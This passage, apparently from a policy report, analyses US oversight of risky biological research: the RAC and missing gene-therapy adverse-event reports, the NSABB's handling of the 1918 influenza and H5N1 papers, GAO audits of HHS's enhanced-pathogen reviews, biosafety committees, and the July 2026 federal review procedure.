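This was a serious penalty for an academic scientist, and it probably made others more careful. But it came after the experiments, so neither the rules nor the prospect of punishment had protected the patients. It also worked only because Cline needed NIH's money, and a doctor with a private backer would have had much less to lose. We can't infer from one known offender how many scientists broke the rules without anyone noticing.

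### The missing reports in gene therapy

Gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, was a much larger test. From 1990, the RAC reviewed every trial under the Guidelines and recommended to NIH's director whether to approve it. By 1995 it had recommended approving 113 trials, according to the NIH working group report *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000). Patterson gave the number as 149.

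The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was reviewing the same trials and, unlike NIH, had legal authority over all of them, regardless of who funded them. NIH came to see the double review as wasteful, especially because many of the early fears had not come true. In 1995 it limited the RAC's full review to novel trials, and in October 1997 it stopped requiring the committee's approval for any trial. The RAC still discussed novel trials in public, but it met only four times a year, while the FDA had to decide within 30 days. Some patients therefore received a novel treatment before the RAC had discussed it.

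In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers had used a disabled adenovirus, a common kind of virus, to carry a gene into his liver. They told NIH about the death immediately. NIH then requested safety data from about 70 investigators using similar methods and learned that many had not been reporting as the Guidelines required.

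Senator Bill Frist said at a February 2000 hearing, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Gene Therapy* (2000), that NIH had received reports of 652 previously unreported serious adverse events. The total was 691, according to the news digest in California Healthline's *Gene Therapy*, so investigators had properly reported only 39, or fewer than 6%. A month later, NIH raised the total for adenovirus trials to 970, according to California Healthline's *Human Trials*.

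These figures measure compliance with the reporting rule and don't show how much harm gene therapy did. NIH counted any death, hospital stay or similar event during a trial, whatever the cause, and many participants were already gravely ill. Patterson testified that most of the events came from the patients' diseases, from other drugs or from known effects such as fever. Still, the reports were meant to let experts look for patterns, which they could not do with so many missing.

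The same investigators seem to have treated the FDA very differently. Raub (2000), a health department official, told senators that a joint FDA and NIH analysis had found reporting to the FDA to be appropriate and timely. This looks like a direct comparison between a funding condition and a law, with the law far ahead. However, the two rules differed in several other ways:

- NIH wanted immediate reports of every serious event. The FDA wanted quick reports only of unexpected events associated with the treatment, and the rest could wait for an annual report.
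- NIH could make its reports public, while the law required the FDA to keep most of what it received confidential. Some investigators and sponsors marked their reports to NIH as confidential, which suggests that they disliked the publicity.
- The FDA dealt mainly with a trial's sponsor, often a company, while NIH relied on the individual investigator.

The law may well have made the difference, but a narrower and more private rule would probably have attracted better compliance even without it.

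People also disagreed about whether the 1997 change was to blame. California Healthline reported that LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist at Georgetown University, told the senators that researchers had stopped taking the RAC seriously once it lost its power over approvals. Patterson replied that the duty to report had never depended on that power. She was right about the rule, but Walters was talking about how researchers behaved, and NIH's working group heard similar concerns. The group thought the change had probably suggested to researchers that the committee's recommendations were unimportant. To settle the question, we would need to compare reporting rates before and after 1997.

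The FDA's legal powers had not prevented the death either. Its inspectors later found that the Pennsylvania researchers had not ensured that only eligible people took part. FDA officials said they had relied on written reports instead of site visits because they were short of staff. But after Gelsinger died, the FDA had the legal power, which NIH lacked, to halt the trial immediately, and it later halted others at the same institute.

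### The end of the committee

In 2000, NIH changed the Guidelines so that the RAC's review came before approval by local committees. This gave the RAC's advice more influence but did not restore its role in approving trials. The duplication remained, and in 2018 NIH and the FDA proposed to end the RAC's role in gene therapy. In April 2019, NIH stopped accepting trials for review, renamed the committee and broadened its remit to discussing emerging technologies (NIH 2019). Only about 20% of gene therapy trials had gone through public review.

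James Wilson, who had directed the institute where Gelsinger died, supported the change in an editorial titled "The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done" (summarised in Medical Xpress, 2018). Critics thought the public would lose something the FDA could not easily replace. *Protect NIH's DNA Advisory Committee* (2018) argued that scientists have to earn trust in advanced technologies through openness and expert discussion.

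The case for ending the RAC was also weaker outside gene therapy. Hammond (2020) pointed out in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* that the committee had been the highest level of review for laboratory experiments with new kinds of risk and had recommended changes to the Guidelines. The FDA could take over reviewing treatments for patients, but no statutory regulator covered genetic engineering experiments in general. Local committees still review these experiments under the Guidelines, which NIH now proposes to replace.

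### Explaining the good record

The simplest explanation for the lack of disasters is that the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared. NIH loosened the Guidelines in several major revisions between 1979 and 1983 as scientists learned the risks were lower than expected. If strict containment had been preventing frequent outbreaks, some would probably have occurred after NIH relaxed it. If the hazard was tiny, a clean record was almost certain with or without the rules, so it is weak evidence of how well they worked.

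Professional norms probably explain much of why scientists stopped work in 1974. Small hazards can't explain it, because nobody knew then how large the hazards were. The pause came before the Guidelines and before any of the bills in Congress, although most of the scientists already depended on federal grants and may have expected the government to step in if they did nothing. They also gave up fairly little, since the pause covered only some experiments and NIH replaced it with rules in less than two years.

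The threat of legislation more plausibly explains what companies did. They had no grants to lose, and in the late 1970s they had good reason to show Congress that a law was unnecessary. Universities faced the same threat but also depended on NIH funding, so the two influences are hard to separate. By the 1990s the threat had faded, and the missing reports suggest that dependence on a funder does not secure compliance when the funder rarely checks.

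The RAC's history shows that scientists can pause promising work without a law, and that a funder can quickly turn their advice into national rules. We can't infer from it how often this would happen in other fields, because Asilomar is famous because the pause held, and failed appeals for restraint are easier to forget. The Guidelines were mainly about containing organisms, so their record is weak evidence about deliberate misuse. We also don't know whether scientists would have kept to the rules for decades if the experiments had turned out to be as dangerous as they first feared and the rules had stayed as strict as in 1976.

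## Case history: the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) has never had the leverage that the RAC once had over gene therapy trials. It advises federal officials, at their request, on research that could be misused, and officials, journals and scientists then decide whether to follow its advice. Its history is therefore a good test of how much influence non-binding advice has, although the evidence comes from a single board and only a few disputes.

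### Mandate and membership

The US government created the board after the anthrax letters of 2001. *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007) described growing concern that research results could help people make better biological weapons. Officials announced the board on March 4, 2004, and chose voluntary guidelines over laws with penalties, according to *New US board for biosecurity* (Miller). Later that year, *Biosecurity a no-show* (Miller) reported that the board still had no members. The board first met on June 30, 2005, almost sixteen months after the announcement.

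For most of its history, the board had little basis in statute. A 2006 law required it only to advise, when asked, on the country's highest-containment laboratories and the training of people who work in them. Congress wrote the board into law in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (42 U.S.C. 283r) requires the health secretary to maintain the board and requires the board to advise federal departments on the oversight of biomedical research, particularly dual-use research that the government conducts or supports. It does not require any department to follow the advice or reply to it.

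The section also does not confine the board to questions that officials ask, except on the highest-containment laboratories. In practice, NIH decides when the board works and on what. Under the charter in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, an NIH employee calls or approves every meeting, approves every agenda, and can adjourn a meeting in the public interest. The charter estimates the board's total cost at about $191,000 a year, including a fifth of one employee's time.

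The health secretary can appoint up to 25 voting members, for terms of up to four years, from fields including virology, law enforcement and scientific publishing. At least eight federal departments and offices also send nonvoting members. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that voting members have held "Secret" security clearances. This partly answers Salloch's objection that scientists on review committees lack access to intelligence, but does less to answer the objection that they belong to the system they are judging. The roster in the NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) lists 16 voting members, 12 of whom held university posts or had retired from them.

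At that meeting, in February 2022, one member asked whether the board would look at how risky grants had won approval. Gerald Parker, then the chair, replied that the board would assess policies as a whole and did not need to examine individual grants.

### The 1918 influenza papers

The board faced its first test in September 2005, about three months after its first meeting. Officials asked it about two papers on the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, which scientists had sequenced and reconstructed. The members unanimously favoured publication, with some added text on safety and the purpose of the work, and both papers appeared in October.

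This is weak evidence of influence, because the authors and the journals already wanted to publish. However, the episode later led to a new category on the list of worrying experiments, for work that re-creates a pathogen, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022).

Another dispute from 2005 suggests that an objection from the board might not have stopped publication. Holtcamp recounts that the health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a paper on the vulnerability of the US milk supply to deliberate poisoning. The journal published it anyway, and its editors argued that open inquiry makes the public safer. If a federal department could not stop a paper by asking, a committee that advises the department was unlikely to stop a determined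 editor.

The board then turned to general policy, and in a June 2007 report it proposed a system for identifying what it called "dual use research of concern". Funders and institutions would look for such research from the start, instead of waiting for a manuscript. The White House did not adopt a policy of this kind until March 2012, when the board was already in the middle of the dispute that the policy might have prevented.

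### The H5N1 papers

In the autumn of 2011 the board received two manuscripts on H5N1 bird flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had written one for *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had written the other for *Science*. Both groups had modified the virus so that it could spread between laboratory mammals. In nature H5N1 rarely passes from one person to another, but the World Health Organization put its death rate among known cases at about 60%. Critics dispute that figure because people with mild infections may never see a doctor. NIH's infectious-disease institute had funded both projects.

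Accounts differ on how the papers reached the board. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on it, recalled that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, which asked the board for advice (Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*). Shinomiya and colleagues say the journals' editors requested the review. Either way, the board first saw the work after the experiments were over.

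Board members spent hundreds of hours on the papers in closed sessions. In December 2011 all 23 voted to recommend that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists who needed those details for their work would get them separately. The journals had no legal duty to comply, but they agreed. *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a written plan for sharing the omitted details with responsible scientists.

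Opposition grew over the next two months. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. A few days later, the US government asked the board to review revised versions with more information about how the viruses spread. On March 30, after a day and a half of discussion, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, nineteen weeks after the board announced its original advice. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted an export licence.

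The board's consensus was that it reversed its position because the revised papers made the research look less dangerous than it had at first. Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp another explanation. He said nobody could make the redaction work, because no international system existed for passing the details to people who needed them and no agency would take on the job.

Both explanations may be right, but they reflect differently on the board. A good adviser should change its mind on new evidence. But if the lack of a sharing system strongly influenced the members, they gave up a unanimous recommendation partly because the government would not carry it out. The six votes against publishing Fouchier's paper suggest that the new information did not convince a third of the voters.

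### The researchers' own moratorium

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Kawaoka and Fouchier, agreed to stop work on the transmission of H5N1 for 60 days. Paul Keim, the board's chair, called it "an Asilomar moment". The pause lasted a year, until the researchers ended it themselves in January 2013 and declared that the benefits of the work outweighed its risks.

Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute, objected in *Nature* that the people who wanted to do the experiments had decided when to resume them, without funders, governments or international bodies sharing in the decision. This is fair, although the year-long pause was of some use. NIH held an international workshop in December 2012, and health department officials then settled on seven criteria for funding such work. These required, for example, that the question matter greatly for public health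 and that there be no safer way to answer it.

The later pause took less restraint than the one in 1974. Scientists in 1974 held off from experiments they had not yet done, while the influenza researchers stopped after the two most contentious studies were complete. In both cases, though, scientists kept to the pause without any legal threat, and a funder used the time to write rules. Both fields were small enough for colleagues to notice if someone resumed work early.

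### The 2014 funding pause and the new members

NIH's list of the board's meetings shows none between November 2012 and October 2014. The list covers public meetings and omits the closed session of March 2012, so members may have talked in private during that time. Several accidents at federal laboratories came to light during the gap. In June 2014 about 75 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned that they might have been exposed to live anthrax. In July six forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in a government laboratory on the NIH campus.

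That same month, NIH replaced a group of the board's members. Begley and Morgan (2014) reported that the members learned of it from an email saying NIH had approved a new slate. An NIH spokeswoman said that rotation was routine and that the departing members had already served several renewed terms. One of them, the virologist Michael Imperiale, called it a "bizarre time to eliminate all institutional memory". NIH's explanation is plausible, since committees need new people, but the timing was poor. Many of the members who had learned the most from the H5N1 dispute left three months before the board received its biggest assignment.

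In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked the board and the National Research Council for advice on what should replace the pause. The board reported in May 2016. It proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for a small group of experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and recommended extra federal review for them. The White House issued guidance along these lines in January 2017. The health department adopted its own review process that December, and NIH lifted the pause after more than three years.

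This is the clearest case of the board's advice shaping policy, though how much difference the advice made is less clear, because the White House had already decided it wanted a new policy when it asked for the advice. The board's review of the smallpox incident, also from this period, came out in May 2017, almost three years after the vials were discovered.

### The report of 2023

The board's next big assignment began in January 2020, when officials asked it how to balance security with openness about research on enhanced pathogens. The members then became busy with the pandemic, and the board did not meet again for two years. In February 2022 officials widened the assignment to cover all the main federal policies on dual-use biology.

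The board approved 13 recommendations on January 27, 2023. The most important would have extended high-level review to any pathogen that an experiment might turn into a pandemic threat, whether or not it was dangerous to start with. The board also wanted to end the blanket exemptions for disease surveillance and vaccine development and to create a fast route for urgent cases. It recommended merging the overlapping policies and applying equivalent oversight to foreign laboratories that receive US money.

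Officials used much of what the board proposed. The short-lived 2024 policy merged the earlier policies and covered more agents. The July 2026 policy has no fixed list of agents and is close in scope to the board's proposal, but it is much harsher. The board wanted officials to review research within that scope and weigh its benefits, while the 2026 policy bars federal funding for the most dangerous part of it.

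### Research without federal money

The board said in 2016 that oversight of the most worrying experiments should not depend on who pays for them. It repeated this in 2023, in recommendation 12, where it called for equivalent oversight of all research the policies cover, "regardless of funding source".

The recommendation had wide support. More than 30 specialists had urged the board to extend oversight to research without federal funds, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Joins Over 30 Biosecurity Leaders Supporting Proposed Recommendations*. Virologists who opposed other parts of the 2023 report wrote "We agree" about this recommendation in *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined* (Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues, 2023). Most of them worked at universities already subject to federal rules, so the change may have required little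 of them.

Nobody has made it binding, although the U.S. Government policy of July 2026 adds a reporting requirement. Institutions that receive federal money for life-science research must tell their main federal funder each year about any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work they do with non-federal money. This should give officials a better view of private funding inside universities, but the requirement doesn't cover companies that receive no federal money.

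The Government Accountability Office had made a related recommendation that a single federal body assess the combined risks of high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work on pathogens with pandemic potential. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that no one had acted on it as of December 2025.

The main obstacle is probably legal, since the departments the board advises would need a new law to carry out its recommendation. Congress could have passed one in December 2022, six years after the board first made the recommendation, when it gave the board a statutory basis, but the section it passed has no rule for private laboratories.

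### The board since 2025

The board last held a public meeting in November 2024. Earlier that year, officials had assigned it a new subject, the risks from computer models and artificial intelligence in biology. Its new chair, Rachel Levinson of Arizona State University, told the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense that the task was to develop a roadmap. In September 2026, NIH still listed this as current work but showed no report from it. The assignment refers throughout to the 2024 policy, which is no longer in effect, and the July 2026 policy assigns the monitoring of AI in biology to a group of federal agencies.

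By then NIH listed only five voting members, down from 16 in February 2022. All five were on the board in 2022, so unless reappointed they have passed the normal four-year limit, though the charter lets them stay until successors arrive. A majority of appointed members makes a quorum, so three people could now meet and vote. The charter was due to lapse in April 2026 unless officials renewed it, and in September NIH still showed only the old charter.

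The health department closed 75 of its 273 advisory committees in 2025, according to *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. The closed committees included the successor to the RAC. The 2022 statute has probably protected the NSABB from abolition, but it sets no minimum number of meetings or members. Abrams describes a drug-agency committee in a similar position. Officials wanted to close it but could not do so without Congress, so they listed it as inactive.

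The July 2026 policy does not mention the NSABB. It requires the funding agencies to set up a separate review body of officials and outside experts within 90 days. This body will review individual projects that might amount to dangerous gain-of-function research, and a funder may support such a project only after this review. The body should normally report within 90 days. It can also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work falls outside the policy. In these respects it looks more like the RAC of the early 1990s than the NSABB.

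### Recommendations and outcomes

| Advice | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 2005: publish both papers on the 1918 virus | The journals published them | Weeks |
| 2007: look for dual-use concerns from the start of a project | White House policies for funders (2012) and institutions (2014) | Almost five years to the first policy |
| December 2011: withhold the methods in both H5N1 papers | The journals agreed, but no agency would run a system for sharing the details, and the board reversed its advice | Never carried out |
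| March 2012: publish both revised H5N1 papers | The journals published them | One to three months |
| 2016: add federal review for a small group of gain-of-function experiments | White House guidance in January 2017; only the health department set up a review | About 8 months to the guidance, 19 to the review |
| 2016 and 2023: apply equivalent oversight whoever pays | No binding rule | Not done after ten years |
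| 2023: merge the overlapping policies | A single policy in 2024, which another replaced in 2026 | 16 months |
| 2023: cover experiments on any pathogen | A longer list of agents in 2024, then no fixed list in 2026 | About three and a half years |

The board's advice was followed fastest when it advised journals to publish papers they already wanted to publish. General policies took between eight months and five years to appear, usually after public alarm. The 2012 policy came after the H5N1 dispute, and the funding pause came after the laboratory accidents of 2014. The two recommendations that nobody carried out both required someone to take on a new job or legal power.

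### Criticisms and the case for an autonomous commission

Ehrlich's essay is the most detailed criticism from a participant. She argued that the H5N1 experiments had fallen within the well-known categories of concern from early on, so the funder and the scientists should have flagged them during planning. Because they did not, the board had to judge in a hurry whether finished work was too dangerous to share.

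Journals are a weak final check on dual-use research. Holtcamp cites a survey of 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7%, or about 12, had a written policy on dual-use papers. Authors can also submit a paper that one journal rejects to another.

The board also had to keep the manuscripts confidential, for security and because the authors and journals wanted it. Ehrlich recalled that outsiders criticised decisions about papers they had not read, and that members could not correct errors in leaks without breaking their promise of confidentiality. In her view this damaged the board's credibility, and the members never found a good balance between openness and security.

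The board also depended on NIH, which paid for the H5N1 research, supplied the board's staff and controlled its agenda. The director of the institute that had funded the two projects took part in the March 2012 debate as a non-voting member. That institute still has a seat, held on the latest roster by its acting director, Jeffery Taubenberger, who was an author of the 1918 papers. A funder has an obvious interest in seeing research it chose to support come out well, although a non-voting expert can be very useful in such a debate.

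Ehrlich concluded that a Presidential Commission for the Oversight of Dual Use Life Sciences Research should replace the board. The commission would have its own staff and budget, call its own meetings and set its own agenda. It would have access to security information, and a department that had funded a project could take only a limited part in discussing it. Funders would be expected to consult the commission before paying for research of concern and again during the work. Institutions and journals could also ask it for help. Federal funders would also have to employ people able to screen proposals, and scientists would have to attest at each review that they had checked their work for dual-use risks.

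This would deal with most of the problems from 2011, because the commission would see projects earlier and would not depend on NIH. However, Ehrlich proposed to create it by executive order, which a later president could revoke, and her requirements for laboratories covered only federally funded ones. She also left open whether the commission's view should control a funding decision and how anyone would enforce it. Without answers to those questions, the commission would still be an advisory body.

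The 2026 review body adopts part of Ehrlich's idea by reviewing projects before they are funded. But the funding agencies set it up, whereas he wanted a commission separate from all of them. Parker, who once chaired the NSABB, has also come to favour an independent body, and co-wrote *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025).

### Replies to the criticisms

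The board's defenders can fairly say that it had no power to do more. Members could not make NIH screen its grants or force an agency to run a system for sharing redacted papers. The board's late involvement in 2011 was mainly the fault of the government, which had not adopted its 2007 proposal for earlier review. Berns was pleased when the White House acted in 2012, by his count six years after the board first recommended it.

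The board's ideas also lasted. "Dual use research of concern" became the central term of federal policy for more than a decade, and the board's 2016 work on gain-of-function research led to the review process of 2017. Parker counts three of its 12 reports as influential, which is respectable for a committee with staff support equal to a fifth of one employee's time. The board doesn't deserve all the credit for those policies, however, because their core categories came from the Fink report.

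Many virologists complained instead that the board wanted too much oversight. Lowen and colleagues, including Imperiale, accepted most of the board's 13 recommendations from 2023 but warned that the broadest ones would slow nearly all American microbiology. They objected to review of any experiment that scientists could "reasonably" expect to produce a dangerous pathogen, because even experts on the best-studied viruses often can't predict how a change will affect transmission. They warned that routine laboratory work might need federal approval and that each institution would interpret the rule differently. They also doubted that vaccine research could have moved as fast as it did in 2020 under such a system. They preferred that local biosafety committees do most of the reviewing, with clear federal guidance.

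Some of these fears look overstated. Holtcamp describes two studies in which NIH investigators examined how much research would need closer review. One flagged 2.9% of 3,444 annual progress summaries for possible dual-use concerns. The other flagged 1.6% of 734 project registrations under a stricter definition, and found on closer reading that none had produced anything a person could readily use to cause harm. If those proportions held, few biologists would face closer review. But both studies used definitions from before 2012, and the 2023 proposal was broader, so the share would probably be higher now. The virologists' point about vague wording also holds even if the share is low, because scientists still have to work out whether the rule applies to them.

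## Audits and official records of reviews tied to public funding

In December 2017, the health department (HHS) gave the NSABB's 2016 advice some force by adding a second review of funding proposals "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The term meant a pathogen that scientists had made more transmissible or virulent, and that could probably spread out of control and cause serious illness or death.

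The funding agency, usually NIH, first decided whether a proposal fitted this description. If it did, the agency had to refer it to a departmental group, which weighed the risks, the benefits and the laboratory's ability to work safely. The group then made a recommendation, which the agency did not have to follow.

Federal auditors have examined this process twice. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) concluded that the process did not fully meet GAO's criteria for effective oversight. In January 2026, GAO found that HHS agencies had reasonable written procedures for assessing risk but published too little about the results.

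### Four referrals since 2017

The departmental group has reviewed four projects, all from NIH, according to HHS. Two of them had passed scientific review in 2013, but the 2014 funding pause stopped their most contentious experiments. NIH referred them to the group in 2018. The group found them acceptable with changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, and NIH released the money in 2019.

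The other two were new proposals. NIH referred one in 2019 and funded it without the part involving enhanced pathogens. It referred the last, which consisted mainly of such work, in 2024 and funded none of it.

Every project that reached the group therefore changed or stopped, which suggests that the review had influence. Official accounts differ on how much credit the group deserves for the 2019 case. HHS states that the group found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. GAO reported that the group found the proposal acceptable with extra safeguards, but that NIH was stricter and funded it only after the applicants had switched to other methods.

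### Why these figures give no detection rate

NIH officials also told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 agents and toxins in the older dual-use policies. Neither 1.6% (four out of 250) nor 0.25% (four out of about 1,600, the sum of the yearly figures) is the share of risky projects that NIH caught.

The yearly figures count many projects more than once because NIH projects usually run for several years. Officials warned the auditors that the figures were not cumulative. If 250 projects were active at any time and each lasted five years, about 50 would start each year, so there would be around 575 different projects over the whole period instead of 1,600.

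More importantly, the two figures describe different kinds of research. NIH based its figure of 200 to 300 on the agent involved, while the departmental review depended on what an experiment would do to a pathogen. A scientist can test a treatment against a listed virus without enhancing the virus. Because the 2017 framework had no list of agents, an experiment on an unlisted pathogen could still require review.

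Nobody has published the number of proposals that met the 2017 definition, including any that NIH did not refer, so we can't calculate a detection rate. The rate would be 80% if five proposals met the definition, but only 10% if 40 did.

The 2014 pause is a closer comparison. GAO reported that NIH identified 21 projects or awards with experiments subject to the pause. Only two of them were among the four projects that later reached the departmental group. The other 19 may have ended, dropped those experiments or fallen outside the new definition.

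### Three explanations for the low number

The framework's narrow definition explains at least part of it. The framework left out naturally occurring pathogens, disease surveillance and vaccine development, and concentrated on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The NSABB warned in its 2023 draft report that this emphasis "could result in overlooking some research", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. If this is the main explanation, NIH may have referred everything the rule required, and the weakness was in the rule's coverage.

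Scientists may also have avoided proposing such work. At NIH's infectious-disease institute, a committee screens proposals before any are referred for departmental review. GAO reports that applicants whose work qualifies can proceed with that review, change or remove the qualifying part of the project, or submit a new proposal. An applicant who drops the experiment is not counted among the four. Dropping it would be a success for oversight if the experiment was too dangerous, but a loss if it was worth doing.

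The third possibility is that NIH failed to refer projects that qualified. The departmental group could review only what funders sent it, and GAO found that the framework set no standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean the dangerous result was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. HHS officials agreed that the phrase left room for interpretation, but NIH officials called the criteria well defined and adequate.

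NIH's infectious-disease institute had nevertheless written its own guidance instructing staff to err on the side of inclusion. GAO took this as a sign that the framework was unclear. The guidance is also some evidence that the institute was trying to find the projects that needed review. But review could delay or shrink projects the institute wanted to fund, which gave it a reason to read the rule narrowly. The audit shows that NIH could have missed proposals without HHS knowing, but not that it did.

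All three explanations could be partly true. The narrow definition has the best evidence, since anyone can read the exclusions in the framework. The institute's files could help distinguish between the other two. If its committee flagged dozens of proposals and most applicants then removed the risky part, deterrence would look important. If it flagged hardly any, auditors could recheck a random sample of the proposals it passed.

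### How HHS responded to the audits

In 2023, GAO made three recommendations on this subject. According to GAO, HHS has carried out the one about emergency exemptions from the select agent rules. The other two were to define "reasonably anticipated" and to publish more about the departmental review. In December 2025, GAO still listed both as unimplemented, along with the older call for a single federal body to assess high-containment laboratories.

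HHS had not published the qualifications of the departmental group's members, so GAO could not judge whether the group had the right expertise. The group's chair said that confidentiality protected the reviewers, and officials reported that staff had faced threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research. Such threats are a good reason to withhold names, but a weaker reason to withhold the members' fields of expertise, which GAO thought HHS could share safely.

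The 2026 audit found a similar gap in public reporting of results. HHS agencies already send the White House reports on their dual-use projects and the safeguards for them, but do not publish these reports. Officials at two of the agencies supported releasing totals, including the number of projects turned down because of risk. GAO recommended that HHS publish such information, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

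The Federal Select Agent Program, which operates under a statute, already publishes how many restricted experiments it reviews, approves and denies each year. This suggests that HHS could publish similar totals for its funding reviews without a serious security risk, though one comparison cannot establish that legal powers make an agency more open.

GAO made 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research over the past decade, and federal departments had implemented 49 of them (about 84%) by December 2025. The nine not yet implemented include the definition needed to check whether NIH refers the right projects.

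GAO found that HHS agencies have reasonable procedures, but it compared written procedures with federal guidance and did not examine whether staff followed them. It also left out subawards, which are funds that a grant recipient passes on to another institution.

### Institutional biosafety committees

A committee at the scientist's own institution usually had to review a proposal long before it could reach the departmental group. NIH officials told GAO that they would not fund a proposal that the local committee had refused to approve. This gives the committee something close to a veto, but the committee is part of an institution that wants the grant.

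The first broad test of these committees came in 2004 from the Sunshine Project, a Texas watchdog group that campaigned against biological weapons. The NIH Guidelines require institutions to provide committee minutes to members of the public who ask for them, and the group asked several hundred committees for theirs. Its report, *Mandate for Failure*, described committees that refused, sent minutes with little content or seemed hardly ever to meet.

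The group criticised the growth in biodefence research, so it was not a neutral judge, and a committee with poor minutes may still review experiments well. Even so, these institutions were failing at a simple duty that came with their funding. NIH had registered their committees, so registration was weak evidence that a committee was doing its job. In a 2008 journal article, Margaret Race and Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, again found serious problems, this time at institutions with high-containment laboratories.

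In 2007 the group's records requests also revealed a laboratory infection with the bacterium *Brucella* that Texas A&M University had failed to report the year before. *Brucella* was a select agent, so federal officials could suspend the university's work with all such agents, and the university later paid $1 million to settle the case. A statute made the penalty possible, but officials learned of the infection only through the group's requests.

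NIH has since made this kind of check easier. Institutions must post the minutes of every biosafety committee meeting held on or after June 1, 2025, and NIH publishes the committees' rosters. Laura Kahn, who has written on pandemic policy, called this "a good start" in an email to the Daily Caller News Foundation, but wanted NIH also to weed out research whose risks outweigh its benefits. Biosafety committees are not well suited to that, because their main task is to decide how to contain an experiment.

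NIH's August 2026 draft policy would change the committees' work much more. The table compares it with the current Guidelines, using NIH's summary and the draft text.

| Subject | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins |
| What the institution sends NIH | Registration of its committee, with yearly updates | A written assurance of compliance, which NIH must approve, for up to four years |
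| Serious incidents | A report within 30 days, or immediately for certain exposures | Notice within 24 hours, then a full report within 30 days |
| Public access to incident reports | On request, under the Freedom of Information Act | On the institution's website |

Under the draft, if a new or emerging pathogen had no established containment level, a committee could not approve work on it until NIH set one. Committees could delegate low-risk projects to one or a few members, which should leave more time for riskier ones. At least two members of each committee would have to come from outside the institution.

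Public incident reports could make institutions less willing to admit mistakes. To address part of this problem, the draft would create a national centre to which institutions could confidentially report near misses. NIH would not use those reports to punish anyone, as long as no one had been infected and nothing had escaped. If institutions trusted that promise, the centre could begin to fill the gap in data on small accidents.

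The approved assurances may achieve less, since independent certification had no clear effect at chemical plants. NIH would check an institution's paperwork and its response to incidents, but the draft does not assign NIH routine inspections. Institutions would continue to inspect themselves. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

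### The Boston University dispute

Another weakness, exposed by a dispute in 2022, is that a local committee can approve an experiment the funder does not know about. That October, researchers at Boston University posted a paper on a hybrid they had made from two variants of the COVID-19 virus. In one experiment, the hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it, while the original strain killed all of the mice it infected and the Omicron variant killed none.

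The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. But Emily Erbelding, an official at NIH's infectious-disease institute, told the news site STAT that the grant application and progress reports had not made these experiments clear, and that the institute would have wanted to discuss them in advance.

The university answered that it had no duty to report the experiments. It said that it had paid for them itself and that federal grants had only helped to develop tools the researchers used. It also denied that this was gain-of-function research, because the hybrid was less deadly to mice than the original strain. Critics compared the hybrid with Omicron and concluded that the virus had become much more deadly.

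The rules at the time did not settle either question, so both sides had a reasonable case. The July 2026 policy settles the first, because its reporting rule also covers work that a university pays for itself. The second is harder to settle, because a scientist still has to decide what to compare a modified virus with, and an institution that sees no enhancement will have nothing to report.

### The review procedure of July 2026

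Under the U.S. Government policy, a proposal for federal funding has to pass through five steps:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, or could potentially become so, and attests to the answer in writing.
2. The institution checks that answer. If the project may qualify, a local panel of at least five people works with the scientist on an initial analysis of risks and benefits. A designated official certifies that the application is accurate.
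3. The funding agency examines the attestations for proposals it is considering and looks for projects that the scientist and institution missed. It cannot fund dangerous gain-of-function research. For potential cases, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to prevent the dangerous result.
4. A single independent third-party review body, which serves all federal funders, examines the potential cases and makes a recommendation.
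5. The funding agency decides. If it funds the project, the scientist must follow the plan, and the local panel checks this at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

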